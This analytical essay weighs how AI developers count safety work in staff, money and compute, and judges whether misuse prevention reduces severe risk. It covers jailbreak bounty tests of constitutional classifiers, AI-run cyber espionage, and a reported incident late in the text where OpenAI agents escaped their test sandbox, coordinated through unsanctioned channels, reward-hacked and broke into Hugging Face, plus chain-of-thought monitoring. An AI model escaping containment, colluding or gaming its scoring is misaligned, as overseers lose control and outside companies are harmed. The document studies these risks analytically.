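OpenAI disbanded the team, then about 25 people, in May 2024. About six sources told Kahn that the team had never received close to 20 percent, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. The sources spoke anonymously, some for fear of losing their jobs or shares, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. Their account is more credible because Leike wrote publicly, after resigning, that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

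This is good evidence that the team was short of computing power, but it doesn't quite prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The company could have counted alignment research in other teams, or planned to provide most of the computing power late in the four-year period, which ends in July 2027. It would have to publish figures to make either defence convincing.

In the *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), sent in July, five US senators asked whether the company would honour its computing pledge. They described it as 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources for "research on AI safety", but the pledge was for superintelligence alignment, a narrower field, and covered only 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. The senators asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI did not plan to honour the commitment, so the company could answer yes without giving a figure.

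OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied to US lawmakers on 31 July. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that the company said it would keep its promise to put 20 percent towards "safety-related research over multiple years". The next day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the commitment more broadly. In a post reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* (2024), he wrote that "as we said last july", OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20 percent to "safety efforts across the entire company".

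That differs from OpenAI's original announcement the previous July, which supports the idea that many teams would share the work, but the work was still superintelligence alignment. The table gives one interpretation of what would count under each wording.

| Wording | Alignment research | Safeguards research | Running classifiers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Announcement, July 2023 | Yes, if it bears on superintelligence | No | No |
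| Reply to senators, July 2024 | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI does not appear to have since published how much computing power it has used under the pledge, on any of these readings. Altman's version would be by far the easiest to meet, because a company with a popular chatbot may have to run classifiers anyway.

### Why monitoring can dominate the total

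Classifiers check conversations all day, while alignment researchers use computing power only when they run experiments. Suppose a developer uses 60 percent of its computing power to answer users' requests, and classifiers take 5 percent of that share, or 3 percent of all the developer's computing power. If alignment research uses another 1 percent, the safety total is 4 percent, and classifiers account for three quarters of it.

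This developer would be a fifth of the way to 20 percent under Altman's wording, but at most a twentieth of the way under the original wording, even if we ignore the difference between its computing power now and in 2023.

The safety total can also rise while alignment research gets a smaller share of computing power. Suppose that, of the developer's 100 units of computing power, serving the chatbot takes 60 (including 3 for monitoring), alignment research takes 1 and everything else takes 39. If use of the chatbot doubles and the company buys enough chips to keep up, serving takes 120 units, including 6 for monitoring. Safety's total rises from 4 units out of 100 to 7 out of 160, or 4.4 percent. Alignment research still has 1 unit, but its share falls from 1 percent to about 0.6 percent. The company could truthfully announce that it had increased the computing power for safety by 75 percent,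 although alignment research had received no more than before.

Better engineering, by contrast, can lower the safety total. If the original developer's engineers halve the cost of running the classifiers without making them any worse, and the company uses the savings to train new models, monitoring falls to 1.5 percent and the safety total to 2.5 percent, although users are as well protected as before. A developer with a fixed percentage to meet would therefore have some reason to keep an inefficient classifier.

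The 5 percent figure is invented, and the real one depends heavily on how a classifier works. The 60 percent is probably too high for Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of the company's spending on computing in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44 percent a year earlier. Free use of Claude took at most another 7 percent. If we use 34 percent in the example, monitoring falls to 1.7 percent of all computing but still makes up 63 percent of the safety total.

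Counting all of this monitoring as misuse prevention would be a mistake, because one classifier may screen a conversation for both misuse and misalignment in a single pass. An analyst's hour can be divided between two tasks, but the classifier may run only one calculation, which somebody would have to count as misuse prevention, alignment work or both.

Training is also hard to divide between safety and other work. If the final stages of training use 10 percent of the developer's computing power, and a tenth of the examples teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, counting that tenth as safety could add 1 percent of the developer's computing power to the safety total, as much as all the alignment research. But the same training run teaches the model to write better code, and the developer would have carried it out anyway.

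### What Anthropic's filing adds

Money should be easier to trace, because a company that sells shares to the public has to publish accounts. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned listing, on 26 October 2026. On the opening pages, the company gives its public benefit purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' interests, but this duty doesn't set a minimum budget for safety.

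The filing does provide a better workforce total for calculating the share of employees who work on safety. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 5,300 employees by 30 September 2026, compared with about 940 at the end of 2024, but doesn't break the total down by function. Dividing the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai found in March by 5,300 would understate their share at the time, because the workforce had grown by about 170 percent in a year. If growth was steady at that rate, Anthropic had around 3,200 employees in March, and the 119 were about 3.7 percent of them, slightly less than Olson's figures implied.

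Tom's Hardware describes three main costs at Anthropic. Cost of revenue is what the company spends to run Claude for paying customers. Research and development is mostly computing power for training and research, plus the company's own use of Claude. Sales and marketing includes the share of sales that goes to partners such as cloud platforms. Neither safety nor trust and safety is listed as a main cost, so spending on them could be spread across several of these categories.

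Alignment research would most naturally fall under research and development, along with the much larger cost of making Claude more capable. Running a classifier on a paying customer's conversation is probably part of the cost of revenue. Running the same classifier on a free user's conversation might be a marketing expense, if Anthropic treats free access as a way to attract customers. The salaries of policy writers and investigators could plausibly go under research, cost of revenue or general administration. These are guesses about accounting practice, but they show how someone could read a company's main costs without learning what it spends on safety.

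Even Anthropic's total for computing doesn't help much in working out safety's share. Tom's Hardware reports that all of the company's work draws on one pool of computing power, and that Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides the pool. Anthropic also sometimes buys short-term capacity, which typically costs more per unit, so two identical classifiers could cost different amounts depending on when the company bought the capacity they run on.

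Computing power could easily outweigh salaries in a money total. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. If classifiers took 5 percent of that, as in the example, they would have cost about $119 million. Half a year's pay for all 119 people in Glass.ai's count would be about $18 million, less than a sixth of the classifiers' cost, if each earned the midpoint of the salary range in Anthropic's adverts for enforcement analysts.

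Share awards could change that comparison. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic had yet to record $23.7 billion in staff share awards as an expense, an average of about $4.5 million per employee. If the listing had taken place on 30 June, Anthropic would have recorded $2.9 billion of expense for such awards at once. A safety department that accounted for 3 percent of that expense would then have appeared to cost $87 million more, even if its staff had done no additional work.

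The denominator matters for money as well. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at 201 percent of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55 percent a year later. Suppose alignment research took 1 percent of those costs in both periods. Spending on it would have risen from about $23 million to $90 million but fallen from 2 percent of revenue to about half a percent. A spokesperson could correctly say that the budget had almost quadrupled, and a critic could correctly say that the company was spending a much smaller share of its revenue on alignment.

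### People, money and computing power compared

We can compare the three units by using each to measure the same work at the imaginary developer with 2,000 employees. Suppose each employee costs $500,000 a year and the company spends $2 billion a year on computing power, divided as in the first monitoring example.

| Group at the imaginary developer | People | Share of all computing power | Yearly cost |
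| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment researchers | 60 | 1% | $50 million |
| Researchers working on better defences | 20 | Almost none | $10 million |
| Detection engineers and their classifiers | 40 | 3% | $80 million |
| Policy writers, analysts and investigators | 120 | Almost none | $60 million |
| Safety total | 240 | 4% | $200 million |

Alignment research happens to be a quarter of the total in every column, but the other shares vary widely with the unit. Policy writers, analysts and investigators are half of the people, 30 percent of the cost and almost none of the computing power. If the company doubled their number, the headcount would rise by half and the cost by 30 percent, but the computing total would hardly change.

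A headcount overstates work that takes many people. If the developer adds its 300 contracted reviewers, and the outside firm charges $60,000 a year per reviewer, the number of people more than doubles while the cost rises by only 9 percent. A company can therefore enlarge its headcount cheaply. The reviewers may still be important, since pay is a poor measure of how much harm a person prevents.

A headcount also leaves out the resources staff have. Superalignment had about 25 people when it ended, but that number would not have shown that managers were refusing them chips. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas, although the team still published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher and run it on vast amounts of computing power. If that had worked, a small staff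 could have directed a very large research effort.

Automation is already making headcounts harder to interpret. Ten engineers who maintain abuse-detection systems today may well do the work of a much larger team two years ago. According to Mint, the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That doesn't mean they did 45 times as much useful work, and the figure doesn't measure tasks such as reading a victim's report of blackmail.

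Computing power is the best of the three units for checking whether researchers can run the experiments they want, but it is nearly useless for judging enforcement staff. An investigator might spend a month linking a fraud ring to one supplier of fake documents and use less computing power than the classifiers do in a few minutes.

An observer who counts in money can at least add spending on salaries to spending on chips, but the total then depends on prices. If chips became half as expensive, the imaginary developer's safety spending would fall from $200 million to $160 million with the same staff doing the same work. A developer can also raise its total by making mistakes. If it spends $100 million training a model, finds that the model is dangerous and has to train it again, it could call the second $100 million a safety cost. It would then seem to care more about safety than a developer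 that got the model right the first time.

Safety work can cost a company much more than its accounts show. Anthropic told investors that customers wanted more computing power than it had, and its revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly seven times what it spent serving paying customers. If that ratio held for additional customers, moving $10 million of computing power from them to alignment research would cost the company about $68 million in sales. This may help explain why managers at a fast-growing developer turn down requests for chips even when they think the research matters.

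Some of the most expensive safety decisions don't appear in any of the three units because they are decisions not to do something. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. If such a delay postponed a product that would have earned $500 million a month, each month of delay would cost more than twice the imaginary developer's yearly safety budget, but the company wouldn't need to hire anyone, buy chips or spend any money.

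Anthropic's filing tells investors about these costs in general terms, warning that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" (quoted in The New Republic, 2026). But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to sound as much as possible like a normal business. If he is right, a safety budget written for shareholders might be smaller than one written for senators, even if both described the same work.

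## Does misuse prevention reduce severe risks?

Some misuse prevention almost certainly makes severe misuse harder. The best evidence is for classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The evidence for investigating and banning users is much weaker, and nobody has shown how many attacks either kind of work has prevented. Protection against mass casualties is the strongest reason to count misuse prevention as safety work, so it matters which staff provide that protection.

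### What developers treat as severe

Anthropic's framework for severe risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model passes CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It passes CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In the September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, its report on tests of the model, Anthropic judged with some uncertainty that the model had passed CB-1 but not CB-2.

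In June, Anthropic had reached the same verdict on Mythos 5, but said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning it can give them serious help they couldn't get elsewhere. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google and OpenAI also name biological misuse as a leading risk.

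These thresholds affect what a company can sell. Under the rule described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company could at the time release a model that had crossed a weapons threshold as long as safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The staff who build classifiers therefore protect the public and also help the company meet the conditions for selling the model. The benefit of their safeguards depends on what would have happened without them. Releasing a dangerous model with classifiers is surely safer than releasing it without them, but it may be riskier than not releasing it, because no classifier stops everything.

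The June system card gives a rough measure of how much cyberattack ability a safeguard removes. Mythos 5 scores far ahead of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks such as writing programs that exploit security flaws. Fable 5, which Anthropic released with extra safeguards, has classifiers that detect cyber work and pass it to Opus 4.8. As a result, Anthropic found that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on these tasks. That is a large reduction, but it still leaves attackers some ability, since the cyber operations in Anthropic's September threat report all used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models.

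The safeguards also hinder honest users. Anthropic admitted when it launched Fable 5 that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and that harmless requests sometimes triggered them. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that an almost comically wide range of biology questions sends users to the weaker model.

### How well the classifiers work

The main tests of these classifiers look for *universal jailbreaks*, single methods that get detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. An untrained person would need help with many steps of making a weapon, so one answer would not be enough.

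In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) offered outsiders up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak for a prototype. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical.

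The researchers then tested an improved version of the classifiers on 10,000 machine-generated attacks. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also refused an extra 0.38 percent of real traffic and added 23.7 percent to the computing power needed to run the model.

A success rate of 4.4 percent would be poor protection if attackers could keep trying. If attempts were independent, 16 of them would give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. But each blocked attempt can alert the company, and Anthropic points out that it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers. The protection therefore depends partly on whether trust-and-safety staff follow up the alerts.

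In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The model resisted for five days. Four participants then got answers to all eight, one of them with a method that Anthropic judged to be universal. The company noted that the demonstration was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, and staff didn't fix weaknesses during the week.

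*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version, in which a check that uses very little compute screens every exchange and sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a stronger classifier. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability, an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions, but no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra compute at about 1 percent.

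| System | Test | Result | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prototype, 2025 paper | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak | Too high for normal use |
| Improved version, 2025 paper | 10,000 machine-generated attacks | Successful attacks cut from 86% to 4.4% | 0.38% more refusals, 23.7% more computing |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak | Not given |
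| Later version, 2026 paper | About 198,000 attempts, 1,736 hours | One high-risk vulnerability, no universal jailbreak | 0.05% of queries refused, about 1% more computing |

The new version is probably harder to break than the older design, but the test can't show by how much. When Cunningham and colleagues retested the older design, testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If the new version were no better, testers would still have roughly a 12 percent chance of finding one or none.

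Anthropic advertises an 87 percent fall in refusals from the 2025 figure, but most of that fall seems to come from changes other than the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues recalibrated the older design for their comparison, it refused 0.073 percent of queries, compared with 0.05 percent for the new version. On a service with 10 million queries a day, 0.05 percent would still be 5,000 refusals a day, probably nearly all of them to harmless users.

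Tests with paid volunteers may also underestimate skilled attackers. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. However, a successful attack can make the model less useful. Two attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74 percent, one to 49 percent and the other to 32 percent.

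*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) has 29 authors, all of whom worked at Anthropic. It appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, so outside reviewers presumably checked its methods, though without rerunning the tests on Anthropic's private systems. The authors credit 15 of the 29 with building infrastructure or monitoring real traffic. Counting only people with "researcher" in their title could therefore miss much of the labour behind the best evidence for misuse prevention.

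### How large the risk is

A classifier can only reduce a risk that the model creates, and the risk from beginners using models in 2025 seems to have been small. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured the risk from the models and did not test how much classifiers reduce it.

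Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce a difference of one person. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

This doesn't prove that the models were useless, because too few people finished for the trial to detect a moderate effect. The results are consistent with the AI group's success rate being anywhere from a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The AI group did better at growing cells (69 percent succeeded, against 55 percent) and got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. An analysis that pooled all the tasks put the typical benefit at about 1.4 times, but the range of plausible values included the possibility of no benefit.

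Anthropic's June 2026 statement about Mythos 5 doesn't contradict the trial, because it concerns a much newer model and more capable people. A well-resourced group could hire someone who already knows how to keep cells alive. But the statement is only the company's judgement of its own model, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with a 2026 model. Anthropic's incentives are mixed, since admitting the danger may invite regulation but also advertises the model's power.

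The two findings do expose a gap in the classifier tests. Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks because beginners would need reliable help with a long series of questions. An experienced team might need help with only two or three, which it could get from an attack that fails on most of the test questions. The absence of a universal jailbreak is therefore less reassuring about experienced teams, the group Anthropic now says it worries about.

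### The espionage campaign of 2025

Threat investigators can stop attacks that get past a model's safeguards, but they may be too late to prevent all the damage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

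Claude's training hadn't stopped the attackers, who claimed to be testing defences for legitimate security firms. Their sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they found them, and notified victims and authorities. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long it went unnoticed.

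The attackers had by then broken into a handful of the organisations. They had extracted login details and sensitive operational data, and there was evidence that they had given other teams continuing access. Banning a Claude account doesn't remove an intruder from a victim's network, so the warnings to victims may have prevented more harm than the bans.

Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers down. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything. These mistakes shouldn't count as a safeguard, and they may slow attackers less as models improve.

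Outsiders had little evidence for checking this account. The training provider AI CERTs notes that some researchers urged caution because independent validation was limited. Anthropic's November report didn't name any victims or include technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other security teams could have searched for in their own records. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes such traces for some cases. The 2025 campaign may well have happened as Anthropic described it, but readers have to rely mostly on the company's word.

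Any lasting benefit probably came from what investigators learned. Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers after the campaign and started work on earlier detection. It also studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and again used the results to update its classifiers. It banned about 2.1 million accounts in 2025. Even if the 832 were only a tenth of its cyber bans, cyber bans would be well under 1 percent of all bans.

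The investigation did not stop the method from spreading. By September 2026, Anthropic was finding the same style of AI-run attack among every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. By then, anyone could download tools that reproduced much of the 2025 group's set-up.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI found and banned a dangerous user months before she carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small Canadian town, but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a school, and then herself, DW reports. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

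In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), confirmed the main facts. In June 2025, an automated system detected the attacker's ChatGPT account and sent it to human reviewers. OpenAI banned the account for violating its usage policy. It also considered referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), as Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports, but saw no "credible and imminent planning" and decided against it. The police say OpenAI contacted them after the shooting (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026)).

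According to the provincial government, OpenAI didn't mention the account at a previously arranged meeting with provincial officials the day after the shooting. Seek Your Sounds reports that the company asked for a police contact the following day.

A shortage of reviewers doesn't seem to have been the problem. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* reports that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the account and that some wanted to contact the police, but company leaders decided not to. Edelson is a law firm campaigning on the case, so its claims need some caution. But if they are right, a dozen people is a lot for one account, and another hundred analysts would have made no difference under the same rule.

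OpenAI had reasons for setting a high bar. It said an unexpected police visit could distress a young person, and it also has to consider privacy. Suppose 10,000 users a year write violent fantasies and one of them later kills someone. Referring them all would send the police to 9,999 people who would never kill anyone. But OpenAI could have chosen a bar between referring everyone and referring only people who had described a complete plan.

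OpenAI has since loosened its referral rules. Staff can now refer a case even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and outside experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult decisions. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new rules, and that work with experts on the criteria had begun "several months ago". OpenAI may therefore have had looser rules before the shooting without applying them to accounts it had already closed, but she doesn't give exact dates.

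The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems, and better detection of banned users who return. The attacker had returned after her ban. OpenAI found a second account only after her name became public, and CIPPIC, a Canadian policy clinic, writes that she continued to use ChatGPT through "various accounts". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police, and the province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

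Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting, because that depends on what the police would have found and done. It is also unclear whether ChatGPT gave the attacker any practical help, so the case is about recognising a dangerous person, which classifiers for weapons information are not designed to do. The shooting is a borderline example of what this field calls severe misuse, since company frameworks mainly cover attacks that could kill far more people.

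### Where blocked users go

A safeguard reduces risk only to the extent that the model it protects would help an attacker more than their next best option. If an unprotected Claude would raise a group's chance of success from 10 to 20 percent, and a freely available model would raise it to 16 percent, blocking Claude lowers the chance by 4 points, not 10. The benefit shrinks as freely available models improve, even if the safeguard works just as well.

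Some users in Anthropic's recent cases had access to other models. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifiers flagged a request from a user affiliated with a military research institute, who wanted help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. According to Leong's *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (2026), Claude refused and the user turned to less restricted models. Another user, who was designing software to suppress air defences, was already running a model on an internal network in addition to using Claude.

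A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already prepared to work without Claude by building a simulation toolkit that could run offline.

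Still, switching is a setback for these groups, which presumably used Claude because it was better or easier than the alternatives. When Anthropic shares its findings, other companies can ban the same people from their online services, but nobody can block an attacker from using a model that runs on the attacker's own computer.

Nearly all the evidence about bans comes from the companies that imposed them. AI companies now regularly publish threat reports to show that they find and stop misuse, according to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons*. Two days before Anthropic's September report, Google released one describing someone who had asked its Gemini model for a complete guide to making biological weapons. Companies can choose which successes to publish, and they can't describe attackers they never noticed.

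CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company found five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic said it couldn't assert that they meant any harm. Counting these cases as five bioweapons plots would therefore overstate what the company reported.

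### Which work has evidence behind it

Of the imaginary developer's 180 misuse staff, the evidence is strongest for the 20 researchers who work on better defences and the detection engineers who turn that research into working classifiers. Controlled tests show that this kind of work can make dangerous answers much harder to get. The tests don't show how many weapons or attacks it has prevented, and for beginners using 2025 models the number may well be zero.

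There is also evidence that threat investigators reduce severe risks, though it is weaker. They have interrupted serious operations, warned victims and supplied information that improved the classifiers, but there is no comparison with what the attackers would have done otherwise. Policy writers contribute less directly, by writing the rules behind the examples that classifiers learn from. Those rules have to distinguish chemistry homework from weapons work, but no experiment separates the value of good rules from that of good engineering.

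There is no comparable evidence that routine bans, identity checks, appeals or fraud enforcement reduce severe risks. They may occasionally do so, for example if a ban for using Claude in an unsupported country happens to remove a weapons researcher. Police referrals could matter a great deal, but in the best-documented case OpenAI did not contact the police. If half of the developer's 40 detection engineers work on weapons and major cyberattacks, and 10 of its 120 policy writers, analysts and investigators pursue the most dangerous groups, then 50 of the 180 do work that some evidence suggests reduces severe risk.

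## Can misuse prevention stand in for alignment research?

Misuse prevention can do part of the job of alignment research. Its tools and staff can notice a model that is doing harm and stop it, but they can't find out why the model did it or train the next one not to. A single safety total obscures this difference because it counts enforcement analysts and alignment researchers together. Some critics of alignment research think defences around a model matter far more than anything done to the model itself. An attack by OpenAI's own agents in July 2026 provides evidence for and against this view.

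### An example with two risks

Assume that a developer's models carry a 2 percent risk of a catastrophe through misuse and a 4 percent risk of one through misalignment, where the model pursues aims its developer never intended. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Together they come to 6 percent. (If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is very slightly lower, at 5.92 percent.)

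Another assumption is that each doubling of the misuse-prevention staff halves the misuse risk. The table applies this to the imaginary developer with 60 alignment researchers and 180 people in misuse prevention.

| Misuse-prevention staff | Safety total | Misuse risk | Misalignment risk | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 180 | 240 | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 360 | 420 | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| 720 | 780 | 0.5% | 4% | 4.5% |
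| 1,440 | 1,500 | 0.25% | 4% | 4.25% |

After three doublings, the safety total is more than six times as large, but the developer has removed less than a third of the risk. Hiring more misuse-prevention staff cannot bring the combined risk below 4 percent, and a developer that hired only alignment researchers could never get it below 2 percent.

Someone who thinks misalignment is a minor risk might put it at 0.1 percent. Doubling the misuse staff would then cut the combined risk from 2.1 to 1.1 percent, while even perfect alignment research could cut it by only 0.1 percentage points. That person has good reason to prefer misuse analysts to alignment researchers. But they have no more reason than anyone else to add the two groups together, because they think a hundred analysts are worth far more than a hundred researchers.

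The example assumes that the risks are separate, so that a change in one leaves the other alone. It also assumes that staff in one area do nothing to reduce the risk in the other, and the conclusion depends heavily on this second assumption. If classifiers and investigators also stopped some misaligned models, each doubling might cut the misalignment risk by a quarter. The sum would then fall to 4 percent after the first doubling and 2.75 percent after the second, and it would have no floor.

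### Why the two kinds of work grow at different rates

Enforcement work grows with the number of users and the amount of abuse. A developer that triples its customers can expect roughly three times as many scams, reports and appeals, and needs more staff or better software to give each case the same attention. The amount of alignment work depends on how capable the models are and how many problems remain unsolved. If researchers find a way to stop a model from deceiving its testers, the same research protects all customers, however many there are.

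A growing safety total may reflect only a growing customer base. If a company's customer base grew eightfold, as Anthropic's revenue recently did, it could hire eight times as many fraud analysts and announce a large expansion of its safety staff while giving each customer about as much protection as before. Dividing the number of enforcement staff by the number of users would correct for this, but the same calculation would make little sense for alignment researchers, because a model with no outside users may need more of their work than a popular chatbot does.

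The two kinds of growth are partly linked. A fault that appears once in ten million conversations will appear about ten times a day on a service with 100 million conversations a day, so a large customer base gives alignment researchers more faults to study. But they need to understand each fault only once, whereas an analyst has to deal with every new fraudster.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing internally how well the agents could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped their isolated environment and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI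 never intended to release.

There was no malicious customer, so an enforcement analyst would have had no account to close. OpenAI had asked the agents to attack practice targets, and it describes what they did instead as dangerous actions "that no human directed". The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, makes a similar point in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) about three recent incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models took actions that nobody had specifically authorised.

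*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found when they investigated the agents' behaviour. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately communicated by unsanctioned means. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on the test, and they then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the results.

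However, OpenAI asked the two outside organisations to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Outsiders have to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the months of training before that.

In that account, a main cause was *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score on a task in a way its designers didn't intend. About a decade ago, a game-playing agent became well known for circling a boat-racing course to hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race. OpenAI says that reward hacks have become more complex as models have become more capable, which the growth argument predicts. Both the game-playing agent and the research model went wrong without any customers using them.

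The agents rarely gave up. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the model had rewarded similar cheating, which became more common during that run.

A developer needs researchers to work out how training produced a model's misbehaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that AI companies systematically log such incidents and investigate the worst ones. Investigators would ask what "motives" drove the model's misbehaviour and how its training and use produced them. Threat intelligence staff also ask about motives, but they usually try to identify who is behind an account, and in these incidents they would find only the developer.

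### Using misuse safeguards to watch models

OpenAI's products already had safeguards that might have stopped the attack, but the company left them off during the test to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that these safeguards, which block customers' dangerous cyber requests, would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe. The incident is therefore some of the best evidence that misuse prevention can restrain misaligned models, even though nobody misused a model.

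This finding is less impressive than it sounds. The test consisted of hacking tasks, so a classifier for dangerous cyber work would presumably also have flagged agents that were doing what OpenAI had asked. Such a classifier can't necessarily tell when an agent has moved from a practice target to a real company.

Two of OpenAI's other results are more useful. In one of its products, a second model can review risky actions before the first model carries them out, and in preliminary experiments this reviewer would have flagged most of the agents' dangerous actions. OpenAI also repeated the test with the standing instructions and surrounding software it uses for customers, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to break into systems outside the test more than a hundredfold. This didn't require a new model, but instructions only help if earlier training has produced a model that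 mostly follows them.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' *chain of thought*, the written reasoning they produce as they work, and aims to cover all work in which a model can use tools. The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour, and if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. Trust-and-safety queues work in a similar way, with an automated flag, a human check and a rule about when to act. Experience of running them would probably be useful here, even though OpenAI sends these alerts to security and research staff.

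OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may well be true, but the company has improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident. How well it would catch a different kind of failure is much less certain.

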